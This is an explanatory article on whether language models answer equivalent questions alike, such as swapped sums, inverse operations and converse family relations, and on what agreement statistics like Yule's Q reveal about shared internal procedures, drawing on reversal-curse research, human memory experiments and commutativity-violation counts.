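# Whether language models answer equivalent questions alike, and what that shows about shared procedures

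## Which questions are compared, and what is at issue

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat systems such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people ask them questions in words or symbols. Most questions can be asked in more than one form. Someone adding 27 and 45 can type 27 + 45 or 45 + 27, and someone asking about a family can ask for a man's mother or for that mother's son. Two questions form an equivalent pair if they ask for the same fact or calculation in different forms.

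Researchers compare a language model's answers to pairs of equivalent questions to learn how it arrives at them. If the model uses a single internal computation or stored record (a shared procedure) for both questions, its answers should tend to be either both right or both wrong. If it has separate stored patterns for each question, it can get one right and the other wrong. There are four kinds of pair, and the questions in each kind are equivalent only under a certain condition.

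| Kind of pair | Example | The two questions are equivalent when |
|---|---|---|
| Commutative pair: only the order of the operands differs | 27 + 45 and 45 + 27 | the operation ignores order, as addition and multiplication of ordinary numbers do and subtraction and division do not |
| Inverse pair: one question undoes the operation of the other | 7 × 8 and 56 ÷ 8 | the second question starts from the correct result of the first, and the divisor is not zero |
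| Symmetric relation: it holds in both directions under the same name | "Who is Barack Obama married to?" and "Who is Michelle Obama married to?" | the relation really runs both ways, and each person has one spouse at the time in question |
| Converse relation: it states the fact from the other side | "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" | the second relation is the true converse of the first, and only one person fits each question |

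The two sums have the same answer, 72. The other examples have different answers (7 × 8 is 56, and 56 ÷ 8 is 7), so a researcher has to check that the replies are compatible, meaning that both can be true at once. Addition and subtraction need no condition about zero, but multiplication and division do, because 5 × 0 is 0 and 0 ÷ 0 has no value, so division cannot recover the 5.

### When "A is B" does not give "B is A"

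The Tom Cruise example comes from Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023). *The Reversal Curse* gave that name to what happens when a model trained on a fact in one direction fails to produce it in the other. The paper calls the two directions "A is B" and "B is A", but "is" can express either identity or membership in a class. In "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", the name and the description pick out the same person. This is identity, which is symmetric, so if A = B, then B = A. "Marie Curie was a physicist" only places a person in a class. "Who was a physicist?" has thousands of right answers, and a model that replies "Niels Bohr" is correct. To keep to identity, Berglund and colleagues wrote descriptions that should each fit one individual, such as the director of a particular invented work.

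Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) state the caution more formally in an appendix to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. (Masked diffusion models are language models that fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, whereas most language models write from left to right.) If training presents a fact of the form A R B, where R is a relation, the valid reverse is B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation, which the table calls the converse. In "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise", R is "mother of" and R⁻¹ is "child of". Swapping the names but keeping R gives "Tom Cruise is the mother of Mary Lee Pfeiffer", and a test that counted this as correct would reward what Jeon and colleagues call over-reversal.

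Even a proper converse can add information. "Son of" implies that the child is male, which the statement about the mother did not. A more serious problem is that the reverse question may have several right answers. If a mother has two sons and the model is asked "Who is her son?", it may correctly name the brother, but a scorer who expects one name will record an error. Everyone has one biological mother, while a mother may have many children, so strict scoring understates the model's accuracy more when the question goes from parent to child. Jeon and colleagues met a mild version of this problem when going from child to parent, and accepted either parent where both were valid answers. Tests should likewise accept any sibling who is a correct answer, or exclude siblings.

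### How a language model comes to an answer

Most language models work by next-token prediction. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. From the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities; the program picks one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product,

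p(x₁ … x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁ … x_{L−1}),

in which each token depends only on the tokens to its left. Training adjusts the network so that the token that really came next in the training text receives a higher probability. This objective tells us little about how the network meets it, a point on which Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, build much of their argument.

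How a model splits text into tokens matters especially for arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined, among other models, Meta's Llama 3 8B, which represents every whole number from 0 to 1,000 as a single token. The prompt "226 − 68 =" is four tokens and the answer is a fifth, so the network never receives the digits 2, 2 and 6 separately. They note that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

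A language model can draw the information for an answer from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers, or from its context, the text in front of it at that moment. When Berglund and colleagues put "A is B" into the prompt, GPT-4 easily inferred "B is A"; the failures they studied involved facts that the model had to recall from its weights. A test of stored facts must therefore keep the fact out of the prompt. A question about somebody's mother, for example, gives one name, and the model has to recall the other from its weights. In an arithmetic question, the context contains both numbers, and the weights supply the method or a memorized result.

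Outsiders rarely know what texts a model was trained on. GPT-4's training data may have stated the Cruise family's relationships in both orders or only in one, so Berglund and colleagues treat their results on real celebrities as tentative. Fine-tuning gives experimenters more control. It continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts, which changes its weights. If those texts contain only invented facts, each in a single order, the experimenter knows which order the model was trained on.

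It also matters whether the model answers at once or reasons in writing first. In the prompt "226 − 68 =", the next token must be the answer, so the model has to compute it in one pass through the network's layers. With written reasoning, or chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps, and each step joins the context for the next. Asked for 56 ÷ 8, it may write "7 × 8 = 56" and read off the 7. The answers to the division and multiplication questions then agree because of the written step, so their agreement is little evidence of whether a single pass would have handled both alike. Written reasoning is less certain to help with stored facts. Jeon and colleagues argue that reasoning can work on evidence that is already available but does not guarantee that the model can retrieve the fact in the first place.

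Telling a model which steps to take can change the procedure it uses. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a test in which three models added numbers of equal length. As the numbers grew longer, the accuracy of Flash and DeepSeek followed a single formula, while Gemini Pro's deviated from it erratically. When the prompt made every model split the numbers into lists of digits and write out each intermediate result, all three fitted the formula. The proposed explanation is that Gemini Pro may use different algorithms for different lengths when the prompt doesn't specify the steps. The second test supports this explanation without proving it, but it is reason enough not to assume that a model has one fixed way of adding.

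The last setting is the sampling temperature, T, which governs how the program picks a token from the scores. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

At T = 1, the program samples tokens according to the model's own probabilities. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, so "temperature zero" means always choosing that token. Above zero, chance alone can make a model answer two equivalent questions differently. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 on both forms. At temperature 1, independent draws will give one right and one wrong answer in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases, whereas at temperature zero both answers will always be right. Repeated tries also affect the measured success rate. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 each celebrity question ten times and counted a success if at least one reply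 was correct. Under that rule, a question that the model gets right in 20% of draws succeeds about 89% of the time.

### One rule, or a large collection

One of two possible explanations for the answers is that the network has learned a general rule. For addition, the obvious candidate is the schoolbook method. To work out 27 + 45, you add 7 and 5 to get 12, write 2 and carry 1, then add 2, 4 and the carried 1 to get 7. The method works for numbers of any length, and swapping the two numbers doesn't change the answer because order doesn't affect the sum of any column. For facts, the counterpart of a rule is a single record that can be used in both directions. A knowledge graph, a database of things joined by named relations, stores the link between Tom Cruise and his mother once, and a program can look it up from either name.

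On the other picture, there is no such rule, only many partial ones. Nikankin and colleagues illustrate this with 226 − 68. One neuron, a unit in the network, becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of number tokens in that range. Other neurons respond to other features, such as whether the first operand is even. No single neuron computes 158, but many small increases add up until 158 has the highest score. In a simplified, invented version, three rules are enough. "Between 150 and 180" leaves 31 candidates, "ends in 8" cuts them to 158, 168 and 178, and "between 140 and 160" leaves only 158. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", and a co-author, Belinkov (2025), in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, places it somewhere between memorization and generalization.

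If a model adds using a collection of heuristics, the order of the numbers may matter. A heuristic tied to the first operand responds to 27 in 27 + 45 and to 45 in 45 + 27, so swapping the numbers can activate different heuristics. The answers may still agree if both sets of heuristics are accurate enough.

Pure memorization is the extreme case, a table of questions and answers with no rule. There are 501,501 addition questions whose operands and sum are all between 0 and 1,000. A table that ignored the order of the operands would need only 251,001 entries, so even a model that only memorized could treat a + b and b + a as one item without having a rule for addition.

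Here, "heuristic" means an internal rule that covers only part of the inputs and pushes the output towards some answers. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), a study of how models compare measurements, defines it as a cue that predicts the model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule, and adds that an account built from such cues does not uniquely identify the model's internal mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues make a stronger claim, because they switched off particular neurons and found that accuracy fell.

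Whether two computations follow the same procedure depends on how finely the procedure is described. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two textbook versions of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. Both repeatedly replace the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller, until the remainder is 0. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. One version finds each remainder by repeated subtraction, while the other doesn't specify how to find it. Any program that follows the first version therefore also follows the second, but a program that follows the second may not follow the first. Two computations in a network could likewise count as one procedure in a coarse description and as two in a fine one, so a claim that a + b and b + a share a procedure should specify the level of description.

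### Why the difference matters for explaining a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network by finding out which parts do what and why it produces a given answer. The two pictures imply very different results for this work. A rule has a short description, and anyone who finds it can predict answers to new questions, whereas a large collection may have no description much shorter than a list of its members.

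The principle of minimum description length makes this precise. The best explanation M of some data D is the one with the smallest total L(M) + L(D | M), the length of the explanation plus the length of whatever it leaves unexplained. For a model that always added correctly, the column method would take a few lines with no exceptions to list, while the table would take half a million entries. Heuristics would fall in between, because the description would have to include each rule and the cases where the rules misfire. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) uses this principle to define the best interpretation as the least complex one that stays faithful to the network within a chosen tolerance. On this view, faithfulness to inputs and outputs alone is rightly not enough, because the column method could reproduce every answer of a network that contains only a table.

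Whether short descriptions exist is disputed. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary hostile to the whole programme, argues that an advanced model's behaviour is unlikely to be distilled into less than a kilobyte, since its weights fill terabytes. If it could be, the commentary adds, the model itself could probably be far smaller. This argument is persuasive about a whole model but much less so about a single task, since a network may need terabytes for everything it learned in training and still add numbers by a short rule. Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that compact mechanisms do form. In grokking, a network that has long seemed only to memorize its training examples abruptly starts to get new ones right, and measures of its complexity, including description length, typically drop at the same time.

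A forum post, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, illustrates the other possibility. It suggests that a full account of one pass through a network might list between a thousand and a million heuristics, and says that such a list need not reveal how the model would act on a different input. Someone could then fully explain the model's answer to 27 + 45 and still be unable to predict its answer to 45 + 27.

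Beckmann and Queloz argue that compact circuits and cruder heuristics exist side by side in the same network, and that it is more useful to ask which mechanism handles a given task than to classify language models as a whole. A model might add numbers using something close to a rule and still store "Tom Cruise's mother" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" as two unconnected entries.

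## What agreement and disagreement can show

Anyone can ask a model both questions in an equivalent pair and mark the replies, without access to its weights. How much the marks show about the model's internal procedures depends on how the researcher counts them. Each of the N pairs falls into one of four groups. Let a, b, c and d be the number of pairs in each group (not the operands of a sum).

| | Second form right | Second form wrong |
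|---|---|---|
| **First form right** | a | b |
| **First form wrong** | c | d |

### Three measures

The accuracy gap is the difference between the success rates on the two forms. The model gets a + b answers right on the first form and a + c on the second, so the gap is (b − c)/N. A gap proves that the model gets only one form right in some pairs. For example, if it gets 90% right on one form and 70% on the other, this must happen in at least 20% of the pairs. The absence of a gap proves much less, because b and c can both be large and cancel out.

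The agreement rate is the share of pairs whose two answers are compatible, which for a commutative pair means the same number. Every pair in group a agrees, and no pair in b or c does. A pair in d agrees only if the model gives the same wrong number twice, so the agreement rate lies between a/N and (a + d)/N. A researcher who has only the marks, not the answers, can use the upper figure, which is the share of pairs with matching outcomes.

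That share needs a baseline, because two accurate procedures will usually both be right even if they have nothing to do with each other. If the success rates are p₁ and p₂ and the errors are independent, the expected share of matching outcomes is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If a model is right 98% of the time on each form of a question, and its results on the two forms are independent, we would expect both answers to be right or both wrong 96.1% of the time. Observing 96% would therefore not be evidence of a shared procedure. *Measuring binding effects in event-based episodic representations* (Schreiner and Meiser, 2022) describes a measure that subtracts this baseline from the observed share. The measure comes from research on whether people who remember one part of an event, such as the person who sold them bread, are more likely to remember another part, such as the bakery.

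Item-level dependence is how far success or failure on one member of a pair predicts success or failure on the other. A common measure of it is Yule's Q:

Q = (ad − bc)/(ad + bc).

Q runs from −1 to 1. If the errors are independent, ad equals bc and Q is 0. If success on one form tends to go with success on the other, ad is larger than bc and Q is positive.

Q can reach its maximum even when the model is less accurate on one form than the other. If 1,000 pairs give a = 700, b = 200, c = 0 and d = 100, Q is exactly 1 because the model never succeeds on the second form without also succeeding on the first. Yet in 200 pairs it succeeds only on the first. A single record that is harder to reach from the second form would produce this table. Two separate records would also produce it if the second were missing for some of the pairs that the first covers.

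### One accuracy, three tables

Suppose a model is given 1,000 pairs of equivalent questions and answers 80% correctly in each form. The accuracy gap between the forms is zero whether the model misses the same pairs in both forms or different ones.

| What lies behind the answers | a | b | c | d | Matching outcomes | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 640 | 160 | 160 | 40 | 68% | 0 |
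| A shared procedure with a little noise | 780 | 20 | 20 | 180 | 96% | 0.99 |
| Independent errors, half the pairs easy and half hard | 680 | 120 | 120 | 80 | 76% | 0.58 |

If errors are independent, both answers are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. The products ad and bc are both 25,600, so Q = 0. Knowing that the model got 27 + 45 right would not help predict whether it gets 45 + 27 right, because its chance of success on the second question is 80% whether or not it got the first one right.

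A model might instead use a shared procedure that works for about 80% of the pairs, with occasional errors on one form. It would then answer the second form correctly in 780 of the 800 cases where it got the first right (97.5%), but in only 20 of the 200 where it got the first wrong (10%).

In the bottom row, Q is positive even though the procedures are separate. The model always gets the 500 easy pairs right and has a 60% chance of answering each question in the 500 hard pairs correctly. The hard pairs split 180/120/120/80, and since 180 × 80 = 120 × 120, their Q is 0. The easy pairs all fall in group a, and adding them raises Q to 0.58, but success on one form still doesn't predict success on the other once you know whether the pair is easy or hard.

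This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pooled table shows a different relationship from the tables that went into it. Schreiner and Meiser warn that it threatens every measure based on pooled counts. It is a serious risk with language models, because some sums are harder than others in either order, and a famous family appears in more training texts than an obscure one, whichever way round the texts put the relationship. The effect grows as the pairs differ more in difficulty. If the model has a 99% chance of answering each question correctly in half the pairs and a 1% chance in the other half, Q exceeds 0.99 even when the errors within each pair are independent. No value of Q is therefore high enough to show by itself that the model uses a shared procedure.

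The obvious remedy is to sort the pairs by difficulty and compute Q within each group, for example separately for sums with and without a carry. This removes only the differences in difficulty that the researcher thought to measure. Schreiner and Meiser favour a statistical model that estimates difficulty from the answers. In its simplest form, leaving out lucky guesses, the chance that person i answers question j correctly is

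P = exp(θ_i − β_j) / (1 + exp(θ_i − β_j)),

where θ_i is the person's ability and β_j the question's difficulty. The analyst subtracts this prediction from each actual result (1 or 0) and correlates what is left over. If ability and difficulty explain everything, the leftovers for two questions should be uncorrelated, apart from a small known bias. Applying this to equivalent pairs would take many language models in place of many people, because one model's single answer to a question cannot separate a hard question from an unlucky slip.

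Q also becomes unstable when a model is nearly always right. With 99% accuracy on both forms and independent errors, the expected number of joint failures among 1,000 pairs is 0.1. If there are none, a typical table is 980/10/10/0 and Q is −1. A single joint failure, in a table of 981/9/9/1, moves Q to 0.85. In simulations with small tables for each person, Schreiner and Meiser found that Q was biased downwards even when there was no dependence, and that the bias grew as accuracy rose. Adding 0.5 to every cell, a common repair for empty cells, biased Q upwards and raised the false positive rate from the intended 5% to more than 41%. Questions that the model gets wrong reasonably often are a better choice.

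Random sampling can cause the opposite mistake by completely hiding a shared procedure. At temperature 1, a shared procedure with a 0.8 chance of being right on every question would produce the 640/160/160/40 table and a Q of 0. *On testing the strength independence assumption in retrieval-induced forgetting*, a simulation study of human memory, describes a similar problem. Models that in theory predicted a clear relationship between two effects were unlikely to show it in experimental data, mainly because the experimenter scores each recall as 1 or 0. Researchers have little choice about this when they study people, but with a language model they can often skip the sampling and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the right answer on each form.

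### When both answers are wrong

When a model gets both questions in a pair wrong, this shows only that it could not answer either, which will often happen if the questions are hard. The same wrong answer to both, such as 78 for 27 + 45 and for 45 + 27, is more informative, because there are thousands of possible wrong answers and two unrelated errors would match only by chance.

The chance that two unrelated errors match depends on which errors the model tends to make. If wrong answer i makes up a share q_i of its errors on both forms, two unrelated errors match with probability Σ q_i². The shared-procedure table has 180 joint failures. If errors were spread evenly over 20 plausible numbers, about 9 of these would match by chance. If half of all errors came from forgetting the carry, which turns 27 + 45 into 62, and the rest were spread evenly over the other 19 numbers, about 47 would match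 by chance. Either way, 170 matches would be strong evidence of a common source, but 50 would be strong evidence in the first case and almost none in the second. A match on a rare error like 78 is therefore stronger evidence than a match on a common one like 62.

*Recall of advertisements after various lapses of time* similarly uses repeated errors to show that certain kinds of error must have entered people's memories. It separately analyzes any answer that copies the one just before, because the person might still have had that answer in mind. Each question to a language model should likewise be asked in its own conversation, because otherwise the model can copy its earlier mistake from the context.

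When two questions are converses or inverses, a model usually can't repeat an error, because the second question contains the right answer to the first. A model that wrongly names Jane Doe as Tom Cruise's mother can't repeat that error when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. To test for the same error, the researcher has to build the second question from the wrong answer and ask who Jane Doe's son is. If the model replies "Tom Cruise", it can produce the same false fact in both directions.

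Matching errors make a common source likely, but the source may be in the training texts. If many websites copied the same mistake in both directions, the model could have learned it twice and stored the two versions separately.

### Agreement without sharing, and sharing without agreement

Agreement and sharing are separate questions, and all four combinations are possible.

| | The answers agree | The answers disagree |
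|---|---|---|
| **Shared procedure** | The column method adds the same digits for 27 + 45 and 45 + 27 and gets 72 both times | The column method is the same, but an earlier step misreads 45 as 40 whenever it comes second, so 27 + 45 gives 67 and 45 + 27 gives 72 |
| **Separate procedures** | One table contains 27 + 45 = 72 and another contains 45 + 27 = 72 | One table contains 27 + 45 = 72 and the other has no entry for 45 + 27, so the model guesses |

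Two accurate tables agree because there is only one right answer and training rewards the model for giving it on both forms. Similarly, if the training texts state often enough that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother and that he is her son, a model can learn each statement separately and answer both questions. At 100% accuracy, agreement is also 100% whether or not the model uses a shared procedure, so answers can provide evidence about sharing only on questions that the model gets wrong.

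Disagreement is more informative than agreement, but it only rules out a procedure that treats both forms identically from start to finish. In the misreading example, the model adds the same way for both sums even though its answers differ. The errors would be evidence of this, since 31 + 45 and 60 + 45 would also come out 5 too low, while gaps in a table need not follow any such pattern. Measured violations of commutativity need this kind of check before anyone treats them as evidence of separate stores. Similarly, a model with a single record of a fact can fail in one direction because it doesn't recognize the mother's name in the question and so never reaches the record.

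Many real cases probably fall between the rows of the table. In a model that adds with a collection of heuristics, swapping the numbers can change which operand heuristics activate, but a heuristic for the result, such as "the answer is between 60 and 80", would help with both 27 + 45 and 45 + 27. The two sums would then share part of their machinery, so the question would be how much they share rather than whether their machinery is shared or separate.

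### One association or two: the precedent from human memory

Psychologists faced the same problem decades before language models. In a typical experiment, people study pairs of unrelated words, such as "journey–worship". The experimenter then gives them one word and asks for the other. A forward test gives the first word, and a backward test gives the second. Under the independent association hypothesis, studying a pair creates two links, one in each direction, whose strengths can vary independently. Under the rival theory, associative symmetry, studying a pair creates a single unit that either word can bring back.

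For a long time, experimenters tried to settle the matter by comparing average recall in the two directions, which is the accuracy gap. Most found hardly any difference, and some took this as support for symmetry. Kahana (2002), in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, argued that the comparison cannot decide the question. He used a simple mathematical model in which each word is a list of numbers (a vector) and the memory is a grid of numbers (a matrix) W. Studying words x and y adds two terms to the grid:

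W_new = W_old + γ_f · y xᵀ + γ_b · x yᵀ.

Multiplying W by x gives roughly γ_f times y, plus some interference from other pairs, and multiplying it by y gives roughly γ_b times x. The weights γ_f and γ_b are therefore the strengths of the forward and backward links, and they vary from pair to pair. If the two weights have the same average, forward and backward recall will be equally good on average, whether each pair's two weights are identical or unrelated. The theories differ in the correlation they predict between γ_f and γ_b across pairs, which is 1 under symmetry and 0 under independence.

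A difference in average recall between the two directions doesn't prove that a link is asymmetric either. Kahana shows that a symmetric link can produce unequal recall if one word has more old associations than the other. Suppose x and y are linked equally in both directions, but x already has five other associates and y has two. Recalling y from x then means picking it out from five competitors, while recalling x from y means picking it out from only two, which is easier.

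He therefore tested each pair twice and looked at the two-by-two table of results. Fifteen students at Brandeis University each studied 72 noun pairs, in six lists of 12. A computer showed each pair for two seconds at a time. In each list, four pairs appeared once, four appeared three times and four appeared five times. The students then did two rounds of recall tests, with a pattern-matching task before each round to clear their minds. The two tests went in the same direction for half of the pairs, and the second test reversed the direction for the rest.

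On the first round, the students were almost equally accurate in both directions, recalling 56.9% of the words in forward tests and 56.5% in backward tests. The mean Q was 0.91 when the direction changed and 0.88 when it stayed the same. When Kahana pooled all the students' tables, the values rose to 0.97 and 0.99, as one would expect from pooling people of different ability.

The same-direction tests make the result persuasive. A Q of 0.91 alone could come from mixed difficulty, because a student whose attention wandered while studying a pair would do badly on it in both directions. The first test could also raise Q, since successfully recalling a word is a form of practice. But both effects should also be present when the direction stays the same, so if the two directions relied on independent links, Q should have been lower in the reversed tests, and it was not. Kahana notes that Q is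 typically about 0.55 between recognizing a word and recalling it, so a value near 1 is not automatic in experiments of this type.

Kahana saw this as evidence for symmetry, but he notes that his data are also compatible with "highly correlated associations". Two separate links that always strengthen together would produce the same table as one link. Correlation between answers cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it depends on what happened to both links during study, and the experiment never strengthened one alone.

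His control also works for language models, with a small change. Repeating the identical prompt at temperature zero is useless because the answer should be the same both times, but a researcher can reword the question instead. The researcher can then compare the Q between "27 + 45 =" and "What is 27 plus 45?" with the Q between 27 + 45 and 45 + 27. If swapping the numbers lowers Q more than rewording does, their order has an effect beyond that of rewording. Language models are easier to test than students in one respect, because a model with fixed weights learns nothing from the first test, provided that the second question comes in a new conversation.

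### Changing one form and testing the other

To get past correlated links, researchers can change one direction and see whether the other changes too. Popov and colleagues did this with word pairs in *The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory*. Participants studied a list that mixed 30 unrelated pairs, such as "baker–mountain", with 30 related ones, such as "teacher–classroom". They then took several rounds of recall tests, with the direction alternating each round. They saw the correct word after each answer, so each test also trained them in the direction being tested.

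If there is only one association, a lesson that starts from "baker" should help the participant in the next round, which starts from "mountain". It did for unrelated pairs. In the second of two experiments, accuracy on those pairs rose by 24 percentage points from the first round to the second. Accuracy on related pairs rose by only 3 points, which could easily be chance, and then by 9 points in the third round, which returned to the original direction. For related pairs, each direction improved only after practice in that direction. The rise in the third round also shows that accuracy in the second round could still improve.

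Popov and colleagues conclude that an association can be a single unit or two directional links, depending on whether the words are already related in meaning. A possible reason is that a meaningful relation has a direction. "A teacher works in a classroom" and "a classroom is a workplace for a teacher" are converse statements, and people may store them separately. The experiments did not include related pairs that participants always practised in the same direction, which would have shown how much each round of practice could help when the direction didn't change. Still, the results for related pairs suggest that equal accuracy in both directions is weak evidence of a single shared association. Participants did about equally well on these pairs in the first two rounds, one in each direction, but practice in one direction did not carry over to the other.

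The same idea gives a transfer test for language models. The researcher trains or edits the model on only one form of a question, checks that its answers to that form have changed, and then asks the other form. The answers to the other form should change too if the model uses the same procedure or record for both, and stay the same if it uses separate ones.

To test whether a model uses the same procedure for two forms of a question, it is better to teach it something on one form that conflicts with the right answer on the other. If the model is taught right answers instead, its accuracy on the other form may improve for unrelated reasons, such as practice with the question format. In *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, Navarro and Wasserman (2025) used this kind of conflict with people. Participants saw a picture and had to choose which of two others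 went with it. In one arrangement, pattern 5 was the right choice for object 5, but object 5 was a wrong choice for pattern 5. Anyone who learned the first rule and automatically reversed it would be drawn towards the wrong answer when shown pattern 5.

Twenty participants who learned only one-way rules chose correctly in 71% of trials without such a conflict and 54% of trials with one, where guessing would give 50%. In a second experiment, the first picture disappeared a second before the choices appeared, so participants never saw the matching pictures together, and the figures were 75% and 58%. Nineteen of the 20 people in the first group and 18 of the 20 in the second experiment did worse on the conflict trials. Navarro and Wasserman had earlier given pigeons a similar task and found no such difference. General improvement cannot explain the carry-over, because it made people's answers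 worse.

A researcher could test whether a language model uses something in common to answer two equivalent questions by teaching it a false answer to one and then asking the other. For example, the researcher could train the model to answer 73 to 27 + 45 and then ask for 45 + 27. A reply of 73 would be strong evidence that the training changed something both sums use. For a converse pair, the researcher could teach the model that Tom Cruise's mother is Jane Doe, an invented person, and then ask who Jane Doe's son is.

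Two sets of control questions make the result easier to interpret. Unrelated sums show how specific the change is. If the model now answers 84 to 31 + 52, it has learned to add one to everything, and its answer of 73 to 45 + 27 is no longer evidence about that pair in particular. Rewordings of the trained question show how far the change spreads when the order stays the same. Suppose, hypothetically, that the researcher teaches the model false answers to 200 sums, and that it gives them in 90% of the rewordings but still answers unrelated sums correctly. If it also gives them in 88% of the swapped sums, the two orders are behaving as one item. If it does so in 3%, the training has changed the answers for only one order. A figure of 45% would suggest partial sharing, or full sharing for some sums and none for others, and checking the individual sums could show which.

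A lack of transfer is harder to interpret than transfer. Training a model to answer 73 to 27 + 45 might leave its general method of adding intact and add an exception for when 27 comes first and 45 second. The model would then still answer 72 to 45 + 27, even though it had used the same method for both sums before the training. A lack of transfer therefore shows that the model can now treat the two forms differently, but not that it used separate procedures to begin with. To find out what the model did before the training, researchers have to examine the original network, for instance by switching off a component that 27 + 45 depends on and checking whether 45 + 27 fails as well.

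## Swapping the operands: a+b and b+a

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested language models on 100,000 additions of two whole numbers between 0 and 2⁶⁴ (about 18 quintillion). The additions form 50,000 commutative pairs, each consisting of A + B and B + A. The set covers all sums of two numbers below 100, sums of two equally long numbers with 3 to 20 digits, and extra sums of numbers above 2⁴⁹. They prompted the models to think step by step before giving a final answer, so the results concern addition with written reasoning, not a single pass through the network.

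In their EMNLP conference paper, Yan and colleagues argue that a model that has learned the rules of addition should give the same answer to a+b and b+a, do as well with unfamiliar symbols as with digits, and never do better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. They conclude that current models fail all three tests and add by matching patterns. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites failures of commutativity among the evidence for this view, although its own study of Llama 3 8B found signs of more orderly processing in stages.

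### Pairs that are right in one order only

Yan and colleagues collected ten answers to each problem. They counted a pair as a violation if the model got one order right and the other wrong in at least five of the ten answers, and separately counted the pairs for which this happened in all ten. The table gives the number of violations among 50,000 pairs. The number before "B" in a model's name is how many billions of weights it has, and a dash means the researchers did not run the test because of its cost.

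| Model | Temperature 0, at least 5 of 10 | Temperature 0, all 10 | Temperature 0.7, at least 5 of 10 | Temperature 0.7, all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 11,918 | 4,783 | 1,678 | 1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 13,324 | 4,546 | 3,232 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7,442 | 3,402 | 3,961 | 151 |
| Llama3-70B | – | – | 5,402 | 432 |
| Llama3.1-70B | – | – | 4,546 | 253 |
| Llama3.3-70B | – | – | 5,086 | 1,771 |
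| Qwen2.5-72B | – | – | 812 | 25 |

The abstract reports violations in "up to 20%" of cases, but the highest rate in the table is 27% of pairs, and the three small models average 22%. All seven models in the table are open models from 2024, and the paper has no such rates for proprietary models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.81% of the sums right, so it could have given different answers to a+b and b+a on at most about 0.4% of pairs.

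The strict count at temperature 0.7 is the best evidence that order matters at all. If the model had the same chance of success, p, in both orders, each draw would be right on A + B and wrong on B + A with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. The chance of ten such draws in a row is below one in a million, so we would expect fewer than one of the 50,000 pairs to meet the strict criterion, even counting both directions. Llama3.3-70B has 1,771 such pairs. If the ten draws were independent, its chance of success on those pairs depends on which number comes first.

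Different answers to a+b and b+a don't show that the model uses a different procedure for each order. In the paper's example of a commutativity failure, the model writes out the same column method for both orders but makes a slip in one. It correctly gets 4002 for 2638 + 1364, but for 1364 + 2638 it leaves out the carry into the hundreds and gets 3902.

According to *A model of errors in transformers*, arithmetic errors arise mainly because attention, the operation that picks out the earlier tokens the network needs, becomes imprecise when a text contains many similar tokens. A long sum is full of similar tokens, and swapping the numbers changes their positions. The same method could therefore fail in one order and succeed in the other, though nobody appears to have tested this explanation on swapped sums.

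The results on length don't help decide the matter. Yan and colleagues found that many models got worse at four to six digits, improved at eight to ten, and then got worse again. A model that used one method with a fixed error rate per column would not show this pattern, so models may well use different methods for different lengths. But most of the sums in the set add two numbers of equal length, so swapping them doesn't change the lengths. A method that works only for eight-digit numbers would work equally well in either order.

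### How many disagreements chance would produce

Qwen2.5-7B got 83.00% of the sums right. If its errors in the two orders were independent, it would be right on A + B and wrong on B + A in 0.83 × 0.17 = 14.11% of pairs, or 7,055 of 50,000. Including the pairs where it is wrong on A + B and right on B + A would double that to 14,110.

| Model | Accuracy | Violations at temperature 0, at least 5 of 10 | Expected from independent errors, one direction | Expected, both directions |
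|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.00% | 7,442 | 7,055 | 14,110 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 43.34% | 13,324 | 12,278 | 24,556 |
| Llama3-8B | 32.95% | 11,918 | 11,046 | 22,093 |

The paper is inconsistent about which directions it counted. The table caption describes pairs in which the model gets A + B right and B + A wrong, but the main text adds "or vice versa", and the appendix doesn't settle which is correct. The two readings lead to opposite conclusions. If the count covers one direction, all three models get exactly one of the two sums right slightly more often than they would if their errors were independent, and Yule's Q is about −0.2 for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. If it covers both directions, such pairs are only about half as common as they would be with independent errors, and Q is about 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.76 for Llama3.1-8B. These values are approximate because Yan and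 colleagues measured the accuracies at temperature 0.7 but counted these pairs at temperature 0.

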